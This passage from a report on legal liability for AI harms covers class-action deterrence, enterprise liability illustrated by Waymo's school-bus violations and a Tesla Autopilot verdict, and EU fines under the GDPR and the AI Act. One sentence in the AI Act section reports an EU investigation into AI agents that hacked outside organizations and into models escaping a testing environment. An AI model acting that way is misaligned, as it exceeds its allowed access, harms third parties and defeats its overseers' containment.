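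This rule provides the right deterrent because the payment equals the harm, but it compensates people poorly. The real victims get a fifth of what they lost, and 4,000 other people get money they are not owed. Judges have been reluctant to adopt the rule for chemicals without legislation, and they may be equally reluctant with AI.

In other cases the wrong may exist only for the group. An AI company could drop any one minor novelist's book from its training data and lose nothing, but dropping all such books might make its model unsellable. If a court measures the company's gain from each book separately, it will find zero every time. Courts generally have no rule that gives a class a claim none of its members has.

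### The standard example with a class for actual losses

In the standard example, a class that can recover only actual losses wins $200 million, the full amount of the harm. If the firm expects to lose whenever a court certifies the class, whether it fixes the error depends on the chance of certification. At 50%, it expects to pay $100 million, so the $60 million fix is worth buying. If the chance is only 25%, it expects to pay $50 million and saves $10 million by leaving the error in place. The threshold is 30%, and the table shows how the other obstacles change it.

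| Who can recover in the class action | Class wins | Chance of certification that justifies the fix |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million victims | $200 million | 30% |
| Half, because the rest signed arbitration clauses | $100 million | 60% |
| 23%, the share left in *TransUnion* | About $45 million | None is high enough |
| 1%, because victims have to sign up | $2 million | None is high enough |

A legislature could make up for a 25% chance of certification by setting the award at four times the loss, or $80 per person, far below the $1,000 in the example.

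If every customer had signed an arbitration clause, mass arbitration could still make the firm pay for the fix. At DoorDash's fee of $1,900 a case, about 31,600 claims would cost the firm $60 million in fees alone. If 50 claims shared one fee, it would take nearly 1.6 million claims to reach that amount.

Suppose the system adds a $20 charge to 50 million bills, 40 million of those customers owed it, and nobody can tell which. Each customer then has a 20% chance of having been overcharged. If the court requires individual proof, the firm pays nothing. If the law gives everyone $20, the firm pays $1 billion. Under Rosenberg's rule it pays $200 million, or $4 per customer. Few people will fill in a form for $4, so the rule deters the firm only if the firm must pay the full $200 million however few people claim.

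## Self-driving fleets and enterprise liability

Class members who sue for their actual losses still have to prove that the company did something wrong. Enterprise liability removes that requirement and makes a business pay for whatever harm its activity causes. Lawyers have developed the idea in most detail for self-driving cars. The older rules suit these cars poorly because traffic tickets and negligence suits deal with one driver on one occasion, whereas every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a mistake by one car is likely to recur in others.

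### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 Waymo robotaxis passing stopped buses between August 19 and November 14, 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The school district complained in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that one car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

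Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Its cars had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and emergency vehicles. In mid-September, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

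Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17. It could update them quickly because it owned them all, whereas ordinary car makers have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. When Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, they had already been repaired.

Waymo's cars still passed school buses. The district wrote on November 20 that five of the 19 incidents had come after Waymo's assurance of November 5. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because it had not yet reached every car. Later incidents are stronger evidence. School Transportation News reported a total of 24 by mid-January, and Talk 1370 reported another on March 25. In its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 incidents unexplained.

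At least one later incident began with a human mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus.

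NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. In November 2026 it replaced the investigation with a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total is not public, that the query is not a finding against Waymo, and that the company says it has had no citations since March.

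Austin recorded thousands of violations for passing school buses that school year, and human drivers committed the vast majority of them, according to School Bus Fleet. But Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". By March the district had given Waymo 25 tickets, which would be a terrible record for one driver but might be ordinary for a fleet, depending on how many miles the cars drove.

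### Tickets without a driver

The district could fine Waymo because Austin's city code makes a vehicle's owner liable when a camera records the vehicle passing a school bus. The fine was $300 when the camera program began, according to School Transportation News' *Texas School District Launches Illegal Passing Enforcement*. At that rate, 25 tickets cost Waymo $7,500.

Police find it harder to cite a driverless car for a traffic violation than a human driver. In Austin, the officer must send a sworn statement to the municipal court, which then has to determine whom to summon from the company. Austin police had issued only six such citations by June 2026, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). In California, officers could not issue one because the state's vehicle code tied citations to a "driver", according to Wheelfront. Police in San Bruno once saw a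 Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them, the Miami Herald reports.

Since July 1, 2026, California officers have been able to send a self-driving car company a notice of noncompliance. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. The notice carries no fine. The DMV investigates, and if the company can't correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

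Waymo's parking tickets suggest that leaving out the fine may matter little. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco issued the company 8,309 parking tickets, totaling $957,008, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. Waymo received about 15 tickets a day, which averaged $115 each. It received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The fines clearly did not stop the parking violations, but the increase does not prove that Waymo ignored them, because its fleet was growing.

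A permit covers the whole fleet, so restricting it costs the company far more than a traffic ticket. On November 17, 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But the cost of a suspension depends on how much business the company loses, which may have little to do with the harm it did. A suspension can also cause injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers.

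### The federal maximum for a related series

Federal vehicle safety law currently sets a penalty of $27,874 per violation and caps the total at $139,356,994 for "a related series of violations" (eCFR, *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*). These figures date from 2025. The White House budget office canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment because a government shutdown had left it without the necessary price data (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

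A company owes this penalty for breaking a manufacturer's duties, such as the duty to repair a known defect, so a car passing a school bus does not trigger it. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation. If Waymo had refused to recall its 3,067 cars, it could have owed up to about $85 million.

The penalty for one repeated failure reaches its maximum of $139 million at about 5,000 vehicles. Additional cars can injure more people, but they add nothing to the penalty. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000. If all of those cars had the same failure, the penalty would be at most about $7,000 a car instead of $27,874. The $139 million maximum is less than a day's profit for Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. The consumer credit cap has the same defect at a much lower level, $1 million.

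### Paying without proof of a defect

A person injured by a self-driving car in the United States can sue for negligence or for a product defect. To prove a design defect, she usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, which means paying experts to examine the software. Their fees may exceed what she could recover for an injury such as a broken arm.

American states adopted a version of enterprise liability for workplace injuries in the early twentieth century. Employers began to pay for injuries that arose out of work, and workers gave up most of their rights to sue them.

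The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a similar bargain for automated cars in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. Manufacturers would finance a fund to pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but they could no longer sue the manufacturer in tort. The plan would start once a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated.

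The deterrent effect of such a fund depends on how it divides the cost of injuries among manufacturers. A manufacturer that pays for the injuries its own cars cause keeps all the money it saves by making them safer, but it keeps only a tenth of those savings if ten manufacturers of equal size split the total cost evenly.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse to pay owners who failed to install an update they knew was critical for safety.

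| Rule | Who pays the victim | For what | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tort law | The driver, owner or manufacturer at fault | Injury and property damage | Negligence or a defect, and that it caused the harm |
| Abraham and Rabin's plan | Manufacturers, through a fund | Bodily injury | That the injury arose from the operation of an automated vehicle |
| British rule | The car's insurer | Injury and most property damage | That the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself |

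The British rule does more to compensate victims than to deter manufacturers. To get its money back, the insurer still has to show that the manufacturer was negligent or sold a defective product. The European Union's new product liability rules also require a defect. But an insurer with 500 claims over one model can afford an investigation that a single victim can't, so it should recover more often than victims would. If it can't recover, owners pay through their premiums, and the manufacturer suffers only if buyers avoid cars that are expensive to insure. The rule is largely untested, because the government does not expect to have its full approval system for self-driving cars in place until the second half of 2027.

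Who pays first matters less when one company owns the cars, controls their software and runs the taxi service, as Waymo does. Under any of these rules, Waymo would eventually bear most of the cost of its mistakes, provided victims can prove their claims.

### Weighing a repair across the fleet

Suppose a fleet drives m miles a year, a repair would prevent r injuries per mile, and the average injury causes a loss of L. The repair then prevents m × r × L of harm each year. Under enterprise liability the company saves the same amount, so it makes the repair if the yearly cost C satisfies

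C < m × r × L

If few victims can prove a defect, a company might leave a fault in place even when a repair would cost less than the harm it would prevent. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly 100 million a year. Suppose a repair costing $1 million a year would prevent one injury every 5 million miles, and each injury costs $100,000. Over 100 million miles, the repair would prevent 20 injuries, or $2 million of harm. A company that pays for every injury would make the repair. If only one victim in four could prove a defect, the repair would save it only $500,000, so the company would not make it.

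Under enterprise liability, a court does not have to decide which repairs were reasonable, which is an advantage when the company's engineers understand the software far better than a jury could. Nor does it have to decide whether the January school bus incident was the fault of the software, the remote worker or the wording of the question, because Waymo would pay in each case if somebody had been hurt.

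But nobody was hurt in any of the incidents in Austin, so Waymo would have paid nothing for them under enterprise liability. The prospect of paying for a future injury might not have been much of a deterrent either. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses around 40 million times a year, and passing vehicles kill a handful of children each year. Even at $13 million per death, the loss averages a dollar or two per illegal pass, before adding injuries. A $300 ticket is a much stronger deterrent. Cities that want robotaxis never to pass a stopped school bus will need tickets or permit conditions as well as liability for injuries.

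### How often the cars injure people

Enterprise liability would cost a robotaxi company little if its cars seldom injured anyone, and Waymo has done better than human drivers in the published comparisons. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance, according to a baseline drawn from 500,000 claims.

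Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues counted crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They compared them with crash records for human drivers in the same cities and adjusted for crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries, although the second figure is based on very few crashes.

Waymo employees wrote or helped write both studies. Outsiders can check the number of Waymo crashes, because companies must report them to NHTSA, but the estimate for human drivers depends more on the researchers' choices. The crash study also leaves out freeways, where California has since found a hazard. And a good average can hide a fault that recurs in one situation. Waymo was driving two million miles a week when its cars passed Austin's buses, and those miles would have looked very safe in either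 study.

The insurance figures probably understate what Waymo would owe under enterprise liability. Victims mostly file liability claims when they think the robotaxi was to blame. A rule that covers every injury arising from automated driving could also make the company pay when somebody else was at fault.

### One jury and one Tesla crash

The largest American award over automated driving came from a single crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend (Carrier Management, 2026).

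In August 2025 a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33% responsible, making its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole award in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. Tesla also argues that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. Winning only that argument would cut the total to about $172 million.

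The award looks less extreme under the formula that divides the harm by the chance of having to pay. Tesla's $43 million share was 33% of the loss, which implies that the jury put the full loss at about $130 million. If a safer Autopilot would have prevented the crash, the full loss counts as harm, and $243 million is the right award for a company that expects to pay after about half of such crashes. If only Tesla's share counts as harm, the award is right for a company that expects to pay after fewer than one in five such crashes.

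But many other Teslas had Autopilot, and every later jury can punish the same design again. If victims start to win regularly, punitive damages of this size become too high. Under enterprise liability they would be unnecessary, because the company would already be paying for nearly every injury.

Neither Abraham and Rabin's plan nor the British rule would have covered this crash, because both apply only to cars that drive themselves, and Autopilot assists a driver who is supposed to watch the road. A manufacturer could therefore avoid liability by telling customers to keep watching the road in a car that almost never needs supervision.

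### Paying for crashes that nobody could avoid

Critics object that enterprise liability charges companies for accidents they could not have prevented. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If so, a negligence suit would probably fail, but under enterprise liability Waymo would still have to pay.

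Paying for that injury would not make Waymo spend too much on safety. A company that pays for exactly the harm it causes has no reason to spend $2 million to prevent $1 million of injuries. The payment raises fares, so passengers bear the full cost of their rides. Having to pay also gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

The objection is stronger when robotaxis compete with human drivers, who pay only if they are at fault. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and compensate 60 of them. A fleet that injures 20 people over the same distance and compensates them all would still pay much less. But a fleet that injures 70 would pay more than the human drivers despite being safer, and the rule might keep it off the road. Waymo's figures put it much closer to the first fleet. A newer competitor might be closer to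 the second, and a legislature could address that by making human drivers pay without fault too.

Another objection is that victims who are sure of compensation may take less care. This is not very convincing for physical injuries, since few people would risk being hurt just because their medical bills would be covered. The law can also reduce the payment when the victim was careless, as British law does. The worry is more serious for financial losses, because customers who know that a company must refund every error have less reason to read their bills. But it usually takes less work for one company to check its billing software than for millions of customers to check their bills.

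The hardest problem is causation. A collision leaves a damaged car, an injured person and a record from the car's sensors, but even with cars, the cause of harm can be unclear. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. Officials told The Texas Tribune that this did not significantly hinder the response. If a patient had died, someone would have had to decide whether the delay contributed to the death.

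In a hiring software case, the main dispute would be over causation, because a rejected applicant who no longer had to prove bias would still have to show that the software kept her from getting the job. Enterprise liability therefore suits AI systems that cause crashes, wrong charges or deleted files much better than systems that rank people or give advice. For the latter, Rosenberg's rule of paying for the total harm and dividing the money among all possible victims may work better, if someone can estimate the total.

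The rule also has little effect on a company that can't pay. California requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages before they test driverless cars. That is about a fiftieth of the award in *Benavides*. Legislators could require more, but only as much coverage as insurers will sell when one faulty update may cause all the losses.

### The standard example without proof of fault

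In the standard example, enterprise liability makes the firm pay $20 to each of 10 million people, or $200 million, whether or not it was careless. The firm saves $140 million by making the $60 million fix. The table also covers the case where the fix costs $300 million, more than the harm it would prevent. Its figures are for a firm that is certain to pay.

| Rule | Firm pays without the fix | Buys a $60 million fix? | Buys a $300 million fix? |
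|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability, every victim paid | $200 million | Yes | No |
| Enterprise liability, 15% of victims claim | $30 million | No | No |
| $1,000 per violation, with the federal related-series maximum | About $139 million | Yes | No |
| $1,000 per violation, with no maximum | $2 billion, all it has | Yes | Yes |

Only a firm that faces $1,000 per violation with no maximum would buy the $300 million fix, and it would spend $100 million more than the error costs its victims. The federal maximum happens to produce the right result in both columns, but it would still be $139 million if the firm had 100 million customers and did $2 billion of harm.

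Enterprise liability works here only if at least 30% of the victims are paid. For a billing error, the law could require the firm to find the wrong charges in its own records and refund them without waiting for claims. If the victims are strangers the firm can't identify, it could pay the unclaimed part of the $200 million to the state, which would keep the deterrent but leave those victims with nothing.

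The firm also has a reason to make partial repairs. If a check that costs $5 million would catch a tenth of the errors, it would reduce the firm's payments by $20 million. If the firm instead owed $1,000 per violation with no maximum, the same check would lower its liability from $10 billion to $9 billion. The firm has only $2 billion and could not pay either amount, so it would gain nothing from the check.

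## European fines tied to turnover, and the end of a product liability cap

American laws that set a sum per violation can produce a total that no company could pay, and someone then has to reduce it. The European Union (EU) limits the whole fine from the start, usually to a share of the company's yearly turnover. More victims can bring a fine closer to that limit, but the fine is not multiplied by the number of victims.

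### One fine for one course of conduct

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. For lesser breaches, such as poor data security, regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For breaches of basic principles, such as using personal data without a legal ground, the limit is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. In both cases, the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. The law sets no minimum fine.

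A company can break several provisions at once, for example by collecting data without a legal ground and not telling anyone. If it does so through "the same or linked processing operations", the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. *Approach where there is more than one infringement*, guidance from the British privacy regulator (the ICO), explains that it would be unfair to apply the full maximum separately to each breach arising from the same conduct.

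The rule's wording does not cover a company that breaks the same provision repeatedly, as a faulty AI system might. In its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applies the same limit to identical breaches that follow each other closely. The Board's example is a company that sends unlawful marketing emails in several waves during one day. It reasons that this company should not face a higher limit than one whose single act broke several different provisions.

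Acts are linked if they come from a single decision and are closely related in purpose, place, time and the people they affect. Ten million wrong bills from one model in one month would probably count as one course of conduct. If the company released a new version a year later with the same fault, a regulator might treat that as separate conduct with its own maximum fine. The Board warns regulators not to assume a link too easily.

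Lesser breaches still count toward a fine, up to the limit. The Board first explained this in 2021, according to Erdem & Erdem, a Turkish law firm. Ireland's regulator had counted only the gravest breach when it proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. The Board told it to take all the breaches into account and to reconsider the amount on other grounds too, and the final fine was €225 million.

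### How Meta's fine reached €1.2 billion

In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under the GDPR, for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate protection. The regulator had proposed to stop the transfers without a fine, but four other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered it to add one.

The guidelines, which the Board was then finalizing, set out five steps. Regulators identify the conduct, choose a starting amount, adjust it for the circumstances, check it against the legal maximum, and ask whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

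Meta's transfers were one continuing course of conduct that broke one provision, so the fine was subject to a single maximum. For breaches of the rules on sending data abroad, that maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover. Meta's turnover in 2022 was $116.6 billion, which made the maximum about €4.4 billion.

The starting amount depends mainly on how serious the breach is. It can be up to 10% of the maximum fine for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. The Board put Meta in the highest band because the transfers were systematic and continuous, involved millions of people, and showed a high degree of negligence. The starting amount therefore had to be between about €890 million and €4.4 billion. Companies with a turnover of up to €500 million can get a reduction at this stage.

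Regulators can then raise the amount if, for example, the company profited from the breach or had committed a similar one before. They can lower it if the company helped the people affected, but not for a clean record, because the Board considers obeying the law normal. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, which was 27% of the maximum and about 1.1% of Meta's turnover.

The highest band is so wide that the same finding could have led to a fine almost four times as large. The Board says the calculation is "no mere mathematical exercise". But a company can at least work out its maximum fine from its own accounts, whereas White Castle could not know whether it might owe $9.5 million or $17 billion.

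It is hard to tell whether the fine changed Meta's behavior. The fine equaled about three weeks of the company's profit, and two months later the EU approved a new arrangement that let such transfers continue lawfully.

In one of the Board's invented examples, a telephone company lets outside firms make marketing calls to its 4 million customers without a legal ground. The number of customers, the company's intent and the years the calls went on all help put the breach in the highest band. Under the American robocall law, one unlawful call to each customer would cost the company at least $2 billion, whatever its size.

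### The AI Act's limits

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also limits fines to the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. The table shows which limits regulators can use in December 2026. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind ChatGPT.

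| AI Act breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Yes |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people about AI content and marking it | €15 million or 3% | Yes, since August 2, 2026, with more time for some older systems |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | No, they start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

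For most breaches, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The July amendment extends relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones "where appropriate".

Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) describes two changes on December 2. The grace period for generative AI systems already on the market to mark their output ended, and a ban began on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers developers whose systems are meant to produce such material or foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

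A developer breaks this ban by offering the system, however many images it makes. If the ban had applied when Grok was altering photographs, the maximum fine would have depended on the turnover of the company's whole group. The safeguards provision resembles a negligence rule, since a developer with adequate safeguards has not broken the ban even if a user gets around them. By Shavell's reasoning, this gives a developer with few assets a stronger reason to install safeguards than strict liability would.

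No one appears to have been fined under the Act as of early December 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power on August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them or fine their developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to August 24.

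The first hard case concerns AI agents that hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to both companies in November. By then, campaigners and researchers were urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

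A company deciding how careful to be also has to consider how likely a fine is. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. National authorities enforce much of the rest, and they have been slow to prepare. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that by March only eight member states had given the Commission their contact for market surveillance, though the deadline was the previous August. Fines have to be larger to deter when they are unlikely, but the ceiling may rule that out. The threat of losing access to the European market may therefore deter a large developer more than a fine would.

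### The end of the same-defect limit

Fines go to public budgets, so victims have to bring their own claims to get compensation. Since 1985 an EU directive has made producers liable for injuries and damage caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence. It let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million.

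If claims totalled more than €85 million, German law reduced them all in proportion. For 1,000 people with injuries worth €170,000 each, every payment would fall by half. Proportional reduction avoided the race between claimants that Musser feared from a cap on software liability. But injuries beyond the cap cost the producer nothing under this law, the same defect as in the American cap on consumer credit damages. Victims who could prove negligence could still sue for the rest under ordinary German tort law.

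The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) forbids national laws from limiting a producer's liability towards an injured person, which ends the option of a cap for products marketed from December 9, 2026. Its table matching old provisions to new ones lists no equivalent for the old limit. Products already on the market remain under the old rules. The German government's December 2025 bill to implement the directive omits the €85 million cap. The directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December", so products marketed on that day fell under neither law until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to December 8.

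The directive also counts software as a product, except for free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that still controls its software after selling it can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. The claimant must still prove a defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely, though the company can rebut that presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a regulator's finding of a breach could help thousands of claimants at once.

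The new directive removes the old one's €500 threshold for property damage, so people can claim for smaller losses. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data that people do not use for work. If an AI assistant wiped family photographs from a million phones and recovering them cost €20 per phone, the owners could claim €20 million in total. A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers are likely to use this defense often, because even they cannot always explain how their models behave.

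The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrong charge on a bill. Claims for those losses depend on contracts, national law and other EU rules. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) mentions a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the EU never adopted it.

### A hundred euros for a leaked phone number

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation even when they have lost no money. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people used a Facebook feature for finding friends to match a huge number of phone numbers to profiles. In 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online, including some 6 million in Germany.

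One German user sought at least €1,000 in damages. A court in Bonn awarded €250, and an appeals court in Cologne then dismissed the claim. On November 18, 2024, with thousands of similar suits pending, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of personal data is itself a harm. Victims do not have to show that anyone misused the data or that they were especially worried. The court sent the case back and suggested about €100 for the loss of control alone.

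At €100 each, 6 million Germans would receive €600 million. In 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million over the same leak, or about 50 cents for each of the 533 million users. So compensation at that rate in one country would cost more than twice as much as the fine.

Meta will pay close to €600 million only if most of those people claim. In December 2024 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations filed a collective action in Hamburg, which people can join without paying court fees. They have to register, and may still need to collect the money afterwards because the case is meant to settle the common questions. If 15% joined and each eventually received €100, Meta would pay €90 million. Collective actions in the Netherlands reach more passive victims because they can include residents who do not opt out.

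European courts cannot raise a GDPR damages award to make up for victims who do not sue, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that these damages only compensate and cannot include an extra amount for deterrence. Any multiplier has to be applied to the regulator's fine. The EDPB's guidelines allow a "deterrence multiplier", but the fine must still stay below the maximum.

### What a share of turnover leaves out

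Companies can usually pay fines tied to turnover, which is a practical advantage over many American awards. The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic group, so a parent company cannot keep it low by running a risky AI system through a small subsidiary. Regulators presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. They can reduce a fine that would destroy a company, but only in exceptional cases. A poor financial position is not enough, since reducing fines for that reason would reward badly run businesses.

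The maximum is also based on turnover in the year before the fine, although the breach may be older. If a start-up's turnover doubles every year and the investigation takes two years, its maximum under the percentage rule quadruples. A founder who expects to grow that fast could therefore face a larger fine than the company's present accounts suggest.

The weakness of the design is that turnover may have little to do with the harm. Let T be the company's turnover, N the number of victims, h the loss to each and c the maximum share of turnover. A fine can equal the total harm only if N × h is no more than c × T, which means

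h ≤ c × T / N

A maximum fine of 4% of turnover covers a loss of $20 per victim only if the company's turnover is at least $500 per victim. Few companies with a cheap subscription or a free chatbot earn that much. A developer that gives its model away could have tens of millions of users and almost no turnover, though the fixed sum in each law would still apply.

A fine based on turnover also costs the owners of low-margin companies a larger share of their profit. A supermarket chain with a profit margin of 2% would lose two years of profit to a 4% fine. Meta, whose margin was about 20% in 2022, would have lost about ten weeks of profit.

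The fixed sums apply however low a company's turnover is, but in practice regulators seldom need to fine small companies anywhere near that much. The Board gives the example of a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 that sold its customers' sensitive data. The maximum fine is €20 million, and the starting amount for such a serious breach would normally be at least €4 million. Because the company is so small, the Board then allows a reduction to 0.25% of the starting amount, which leaves between €10,000 and €50,000. That is proportionate to the app's income, but it would be the same if the app had sold the data of ten times as many people, provided the breach stayed within the same band of seriousness.

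### The standard example at 4% of turnover

Suppose that a law with these limits covers the faulty AI system in the standard example and that a euro is worth a dollar. The table also shows a start-up with a turnover of $100 million whose system makes the same error, affecting the same 10 million people. The starting amounts follow the Board's guidelines and include the reduction allowed for the start-up's size.

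| Fine | Firm with $2 billion in turnover | Start-up with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under the GDPR's 4% limit | $80 million | $20 million |
| Starting amount, high seriousness | $16 million to $80 million | $0.3 million to $4 million |
| Starting amount, medium seriousness | $8 million to $16 million | $0.2 million to $0.8 million |
| AI Act maximum for general-purpose models | $60 million | $15 million |
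| AI Act maximum for banned practices | $140 million | $35 million, or $7 million if relief for small firms applies |

The maximum fine, 4% of turnover, is $80 million, which is more than the $60 million cost of the fix but less than the $200 million harm. The fix is therefore worth its cost to the firm only if the chance of a maximum fine is above 75%. If the regulator treated the error as moderately serious, it would start from a fine of no more than $16 million, and the firm would save money by leaving the system as it was.

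The start-up would not buy the fix even if it were certain to pay any of the fines in the table. A higher percentage would help only with the larger firm. At 10% of turnover, the limit in EU competition law, the larger firm's maximum fine would be $200 million, equal to the harm. The start-up's fine would have to be 200% of its turnover to match that.

Refunds could make up part of the difference. If the larger firm is certain to pay a $16 million fine, the fix is worth buying once 22% of the victims recover their $20, compared with 30% if there were no fine. For the start-up, a certain fine of $4 million lowers that share only to 28%. It also may not have $60 million for either the fix or the refunds.

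## Nuclear accident law and the insurance of AI

Fines and damages deter a start-up only up to the sum it can pay. A legislature can address this by making the start-up buy insurance before it does any harm, as the United States has required of nuclear power companies since 1957. Several writers want a similar law for AI. But the insurer must be able to pay, which is hard when one faulty model can cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

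### Who pays after a reactor accident

The Price-Anderson Act covers the public's injuries, property damage and evacuation costs from a nuclear accident. Reactor owners must take on all the liability, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner or a supplier made the mistake. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, so victims don't need to prove that the owner was careless. The table shows where the money comes from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

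| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
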